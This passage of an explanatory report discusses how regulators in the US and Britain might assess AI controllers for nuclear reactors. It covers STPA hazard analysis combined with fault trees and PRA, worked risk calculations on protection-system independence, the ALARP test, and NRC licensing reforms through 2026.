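The proposal has moved slowly. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, August 2022) asked the NRC's commissioners to allow arguments about risk in this area, including arguments for having no separate automatic backup. The commissioners agreed to expand the policy. In July 2023 NEI rewrote its guidance, under the same title, as a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The guidance now uses STPA through HAZCADS, the EPRI-sponsored method that combines STPA with fault trees. NEI asked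 the NRC to review and endorse the document.

Two years later, NEI and the NRC were still preparing for a formal submission. NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) lists a two-day exercise in July 2025 at which NEI planned to demonstrate the method. NRC's *Summary of July 23 and 24, 2025, Public Meeting* (2025) refers to another draft. The NRC does not appear to have endorsed the guidance since.

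### UCAs in a fault tree

Idaho National Laboratory's redundancy-guided STPA combines the two methods more closely. The analyst draws a fault tree that includes each copy of the equipment, uses STPA to find each copy's UCAs, and adds those UCAs to the tree as basic events. If one flaw can cause the same UCA in every copy, the tree shows that a single event can defeat all of them. Koivisto cites a 2023 study by Bao and colleagues that used this approach to look for common-cause failures in a plant's digital systems.

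In a hardware fault tree for a four-channel protection system, for example, several channels have to fail before the reactor misses a trip. Adding the event "the channel does not order a trip when pressure is high, because all channels use the same wrong limit" shows a way to lose all four at once. Engineers can correct the limit or give one channel different software without knowing the event's probability. They still need that probability to calculate the accident frequency, and STPA cannot provide it.

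Koivisto describes a less ambitious Finnish study from 2024, in which Berger and colleagues applied STPA to the feedwater system of two reactors at Olkiluoto. They added risk priority numbers, the scores from FMEA, to help decide which results deserved the most work. Koivisto calls this a crude way of setting priorities.

A priority number also cannot be used as an input to a PRA, because it has no units. Suppose analysts score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. A catastrophic scenario scored 10 × 2 × 5 and a moderate one scored 4 × 5 × 5 both get 100. These numbers can help a team decide which scenarios to review first, but equal scores do not show that two scenarios are equally acceptable, and a regulator cannot compare a score of 100 with a limit on core damage frequency.

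### Relying on the protection system

An applicant can get an AI controller licensed without knowing how often it will give a dangerous command, by making minimal safety claims for the AI and relying on conventional protection to keep the plant safe. KAERI's startup system and the PUR-1 test both followed this principle by keeping safety systems separate from the automation.

Under this approach, a dangerous command from the AI is one more reason for the protection system to act. Each occasion on which it has to act is called a demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has 0.1 demands a year and that its protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The accident frequency is

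0.1 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100,000 a year

The main advantage is that the applicant needs much less evidence about the AI. If a system runs for *T* years without a dangerous event, and events are random and independent, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*T* a year. To show that an AI with no protection system behind it causes fewer than one accident in 100,000 years, they would need about 300,000 years of operation without an accident. To show that an AI places fewer than 0.1 demands a year on a protection system, they would need about 30 years without a demand, which ten identical reactors could provide in three years. Both figures assume that future conditions resemble past ones and that nobody retrains the AI, because retraining would make the earlier record much weaker evidence.

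The argument depends on the protection system being independent of whatever caused the demand. Suppose that 1% of the demands come from a faulty pressure sensor that both the AI and the protection system use. The sensor sticks at a low reading, the AI adds water to raise the pressure, and the protection system sees no reason to trip. In these cases the protection always fails, so the accident frequency becomes

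0.1 × (0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 1 in 1,000 a year

This is about 100 times higher than before. Making the protection system ten times more reliable in the other 99% of cases would lower the total by less than 1%. A separate sensor would remove almost all of the extra risk.

STPA and PRA are useful together here because the STPA control structure diagram shows that one sensor feeds two controllers, and the PRA calculation shows how much that affects risk. The NRC's general design criteria already require plants to separate protection from control, but some shared causes are harder to see than a shared sensor. For example, an AI assistant that gives technicians the wrong calibration value for both sets of sensors could have the same effect without being connected to either set.

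A protection system also cannot prevent some dangers. For example, a MARVEL engine left running after a trip keeps cooling the reactor, even though the protection system has already acted. The figure of 1 in 10,000 applies only to the kinds of demand the designers expected, and an AI may put the plant into states they never considered.

The applicant therefore still has to analyse the AI's commands. For each UCA, the analysis should identify which equipment would prevent the loss, whether that equipment shares anything with the AI, and whether it would act in time. A monitor that filters the AI's commands can reduce the number of demands on that equipment, but it should not count as a second layer of protection if it relies on the same readings as the AI. Where no independent equipment covers a UCA, the designers can add some or take the command away from the AI.

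### How much safety is enough?

In Britain, the operator of a plant must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator can stop only when the money, time or trouble needed for a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Meeting a numerical target is not enough, because the operator of a fairly safe plant must still make cheap improvements. Mascherona and colleagues use ALARP as their standard for automation and require that control can pass between an AI and a human operator at an acceptable risk.

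The invented reactor above shows how the test works. Suppose an accident would cost £500 million and the plant will run for 40 years. A separate pressure sensor would prevent about 0.001 accidents a year, or 0.04 over the plant's life, which is worth £20 million. If the sensor costs £1 million, the operator has to install it. Suppose a second protection system would then remove 90% of the remaining risk. It would prevent 0.00036 accidents over 40 years, which is worth £180,000. If it also costs £1 million, its cost is five to six times its benefit, and whether the operator has to install it depends on what "grossly" means.

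STPA helps with half of this test. Each loss scenario suggests possible improvements, so the operator cannot easily claim that nobody thought of them. For example, an analysis of takeovers might suggest a display that shows what the AI has been doing, and the operator would have to explain in its ALARP argument why the plant does not have one. But STPA does not measure how much each improvement reduces the risk. Engineers often deal with this by following established good practice, but there is still little of it for learned controllers.

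The British government is now changing how the test works. A taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticised an overly conservative culture and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. It also called for safety cases to become working documents for operators again, instead of "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". In its response, published by UK Parliament in March 2026, the government promised an independent panel to review how the nuclear industry interprets tolerable risk. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

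The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British plants, supports the change. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that operators have committed to simpler safety cases and that new methods should be fully in use by mid-2027. STPA could simplify a safety case by linking each requirement to a hazard, but it could also make the case much longer by adding hundreds of scenarios. These reforms address how much risk reduction is enough, but not what evidence would show that a learned controller has achieved it.

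### What NRC staff were unsure about

The NRC staff who tried STPA in 2021 liked the method, but they were cautious about relying on it for a licence. They were most concerned about a safety system whose copies all use the same design, where the applicant's main argument is that STPA has found every significant hazard. Thomas and colleagues record six sources of uncertainty:

1. The staff had no experience of using STPA on such a case, and did not know how much the result depends on the analysts' skill.
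2. They had no guidance for reviewing an application of this kind.
3. Applicants had no guidance from the NRC for preparing one.
4. The NRC had no specific criteria for judging whether analysts, checkers and suppliers were competent. The staff suggested its licensing of reactor operators as a model.
5. The information going into the analysis might be poor. Requirements might be too vague to test, and later design or programming might introduce new hazards.
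6. It was unclear what other evidence an applicant would need to show that the finished system meets the requirements.

More training and guidance could resolve the first four. The last two become harder to resolve with a learned controller. In a conventional program, a reviewer can trace a requirement such as "do not close the valve when nothing is wrong" to particular lines of code. A neural network has no such lines, so evidence that it meets the requirement has to come from tests, from a monitor with written rules, or from limits on what the network can command. The staff believed that current verification practice would be inadequate even for conventional software unless it had a different backup.

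A year later, NRC researcher Rebstock (2022) was more impatient, arguing in *Hazard Analysis* that the NRC already knows enough to write guidance and that STPA and related methods are becoming dominant for complex digital systems. NRC's *RIL-1101*, a 2015 document on evaluating an applicant's hazard analysis, provided much of the groundwork. Rebstock accepts that a reviewer can show that a statement in such an analysis is wrong but cannot prove that nothing is missing. He still thinks hazard analysis may be the only way to get adequate assurance for digital systems "of more than trivial complexity".

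If both points are right, regulators will have to accept some analyses that nobody can prove complete. That makes the analysts' qualifications more important, as Rebstock emphasises in his report, which does not represent an NRC position. It also strengthens the case for independent protection, which can still work when the analysis has missed the cause of a problem.

### The NRC's rules in late 2026

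The NRC is also rewriting its licensing rules. On 1 July 2026 it proposed what it calls its most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). The proposal runs to more than 550 pages, and Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarises 17 main provisions, none of which deals specifically with AI. Public comments were due by 31 August. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the final version to reach the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

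Several provisions could affect a plant that wants to use AI for control. One would let operators use PRA results to show that a change to the plant does not need the NRC's approval in advance. They would have to show that the change would at most minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, and consider safety margins and layers of defence. This could work well for replacing a pump. But if a plant's PRA models control software in little detail, replacing a conventional controller with a learned one might hardly change the calculated risk, even if the actual risk changed much more. It would be sensible to require an STPA of the new controller before an operator could use this provision.

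Another provision would let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria within an ordinary application, instead of requesting a separate exemption. Those criteria include the separation of protection from control. An applicant who wanted an AI and the protection system to share sensors would still have to justify this to the NRC, but the procedure would be easier. The proposal would also use thresholds backed by data to define which events a safety assessment must cover. Such thresholds are difficult to apply to a new AI controller's mistakes, because a lack of past events may only mean that the controller hasn't been in use for long.

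The proposed quality assurance rules are relevant to the staff's worry about suppliers because plants could choose a more flexible set, under which the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers where it considers this appropriate. A supplier that trains a reactor's AI makes decisions about data and rewards that can cause UCAs, as in the pressuriser example, so it would be a poor candidate for less oversight. Nieh acknowledged that the value of the reforms will depend partly on the skills of NRC staff.

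A narrower change could give hazard analysis a firmer place in the rules. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) recommends adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, an engineering standard for nuclear safety systems. Rebstock notes that this edition requires an analysis to establish what the system must be designed to withstand, and that this could easily mean a hazard analysis. Adopting it would not make STPA compulsory. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 30 October 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

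The NRC finalised another rule in October 2026 that lets developers support a commercial application with analyses and test data from government reactor programmes. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) explains that the NRC will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. Government test reactors could therefore provide evidence about AI control. Smooth operation would mainly show that the AI copes with ordinary conditions. Tests would be more useful if engineers chose them from the list of the AI's UCAs, ran the most dangerous tests in a simulator, and used the reactor to check that the simulator is accurate.
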